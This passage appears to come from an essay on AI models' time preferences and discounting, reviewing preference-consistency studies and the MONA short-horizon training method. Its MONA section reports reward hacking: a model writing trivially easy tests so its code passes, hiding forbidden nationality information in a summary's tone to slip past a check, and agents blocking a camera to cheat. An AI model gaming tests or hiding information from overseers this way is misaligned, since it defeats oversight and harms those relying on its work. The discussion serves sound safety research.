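A more serious objection is that a model's preferences depend on details that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently. But changing the order in which the investments were listed, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one to another. These changes could alter the ranking only when a model was nearly indifferent between the investments.

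That exception matters a great deal for discount rates, because each point on a discount curve estimates the sum at which a model is indifferent between now and later, and its choices are easiest to sway at that point. Buchanan and Foster studied risk, not delay, so the problem may be smaller for time preferences, but there is no obvious reason it should be.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that a model that always picks "A", whichever outcome has that label, is using the letter to express indifference, much as a person might take the first thing on offer. Counting such cases as 50–50 made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. They also asked GPT-4o and its smaller version the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long software logs, and the utilities barely changed. Stable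 utilities are compatible with always picking "A" in some cases, because a ranking of many outcomes can stay almost the same while choices between nearly equal outcomes vary.

The best evidence that patience scores don't depend much on a test's wording comes from Fish and colleagues, who tested patience directly. They reworded their test in 36 ways, and the scores changed little.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This counts against using a language model to predict what other people want. It is weaker evidence about what the model itself would choose, since a model could judge other people's preferences poorly and still have definite preferences of its own.

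Even a stable ranking of outcomes may have little to do with what a model tries to achieve. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment with seven models that had coherent rankings. The models wrote essays, summarized grant proposals, reported on technical failures and translated texts from Chinese. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake found the work no better when the model ranked that outcome high than when it ranked it low. A model like this might reliably answer that it would rather the universe lasted longer, and still work no harder on a task that would make the universe last longer.

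### Training with a short horizon

A developer can also set a time horizon on purpose. In reinforcement learning (training with rewards), each action ordinarily gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the AI system learns to set things up for later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove that credit in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The system is trained only on the reward for the present step, which is the same as using a discount factor of zero. An overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future, but the system gets no credit for how things actually turn out.

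In the main experiments, ordinary training and MONA started from the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and used the same rewards. In one task, the model first wrote ten tests for a piece of software and earned a reward if they were correct. It then wrote the software and earned a reward if the software passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. It earned high rewards, but its software did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Under MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better software.

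The other task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. In the researchers' invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide the answer in the summary's tone, so that a Welsh teacher's finances sounded healthy and an English teacher's identical finances sounded worrying. Trained with MONA, it decided about as accurately as possible without knowing the nationality.

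The effect of the horizon is clearest in a simple simulated world where an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice, so cheating earns a higher total as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to cheat, but the agent trained with MONA didn't, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward.

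Agents trained with MONA will almost by definition collect less of the measured reward than those trained in the ordinary way, and they give up good plans along with bad ones if the overseer can't see the point of them. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. A program trained with MONA would probably never have found it. In the simulated world, agents also needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was unreliable. The researchers don't recommend the method for present systems, whose mistakes people can still catch in other ways.

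The same model with the same rewards can learn to plan for later or not, depending on a setting that its developers choose, and this bears on the claim about the end of the universe. Other methods also suggest that developers can shape a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster used further training to give a model chosen attitudes to risk. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a model's internal activity while it ran, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, although stronger interventions made its writing worse.

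Mazeika and colleagues report that the more capable models were, the more alike their utilities became, which seems to favour the view that intelligence itself leads to particular values. But they suspect that the utilities converged because the models were trained on much the same text. They could also change a model's values deliberately. Further training raised a small model's agreement with a simulated assembly of citizens from 73% to 91%.

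Training over a longer horizon usually produces a more powerful system, so horizon and capability are not completely independent. An agent trained over a short horizon may also still care about the future. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might have learned to act as a character that pursues aims never rewarded in training. In MONA, the overseer can also approve actions for their expected effects, however distant. If the overseer approved of work on surviving the heat death, MONA could produce an agent that worked on it one approved step at a time.

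### Long tasks and long views

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. This is a gain in skill, and it doesn't show that their goals concern a more distant future. An agent could run a ten-year building project while wanting only approval for each day's work. Another could care only about the last moment of time and be unable to carry out even simple tasks.

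A test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows that a model can easily look patient when its choices depend on the layout of the question. They offered models $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choices depended on where the option appeared in the question, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 respected the deadline at least 95% of the time. Some smaller models in Anthropic's Claude family did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

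### From five years to a trillion

The longest delay in *Utility Engineering*'s money test is five years, and a trillion years is 200 billion times as long. An agent that discounts hyperbolically might still give up almost anything for a large enough gain a trillion years away, while one that discounts exponentially would ignore such a gain unless its discount rate were tiny.

A five-year test can tell a hyperbolic discount curve from an exponential one if both halve in the first 200 days, because after five years the hyperbola would be at 0.10 and the exponential at 0.002. But the test can't rule out a curve that follows the hyperbola for five years and then falls by 1% a year for ever. A model with that curve would give the same answers in the test as a hyperbolic one, and it would ignore the end of the universe as completely as the Discounting agent does.

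The choices are also about money, so a model trained on a lot of financial advice may be repeating what a sensible investor would say.
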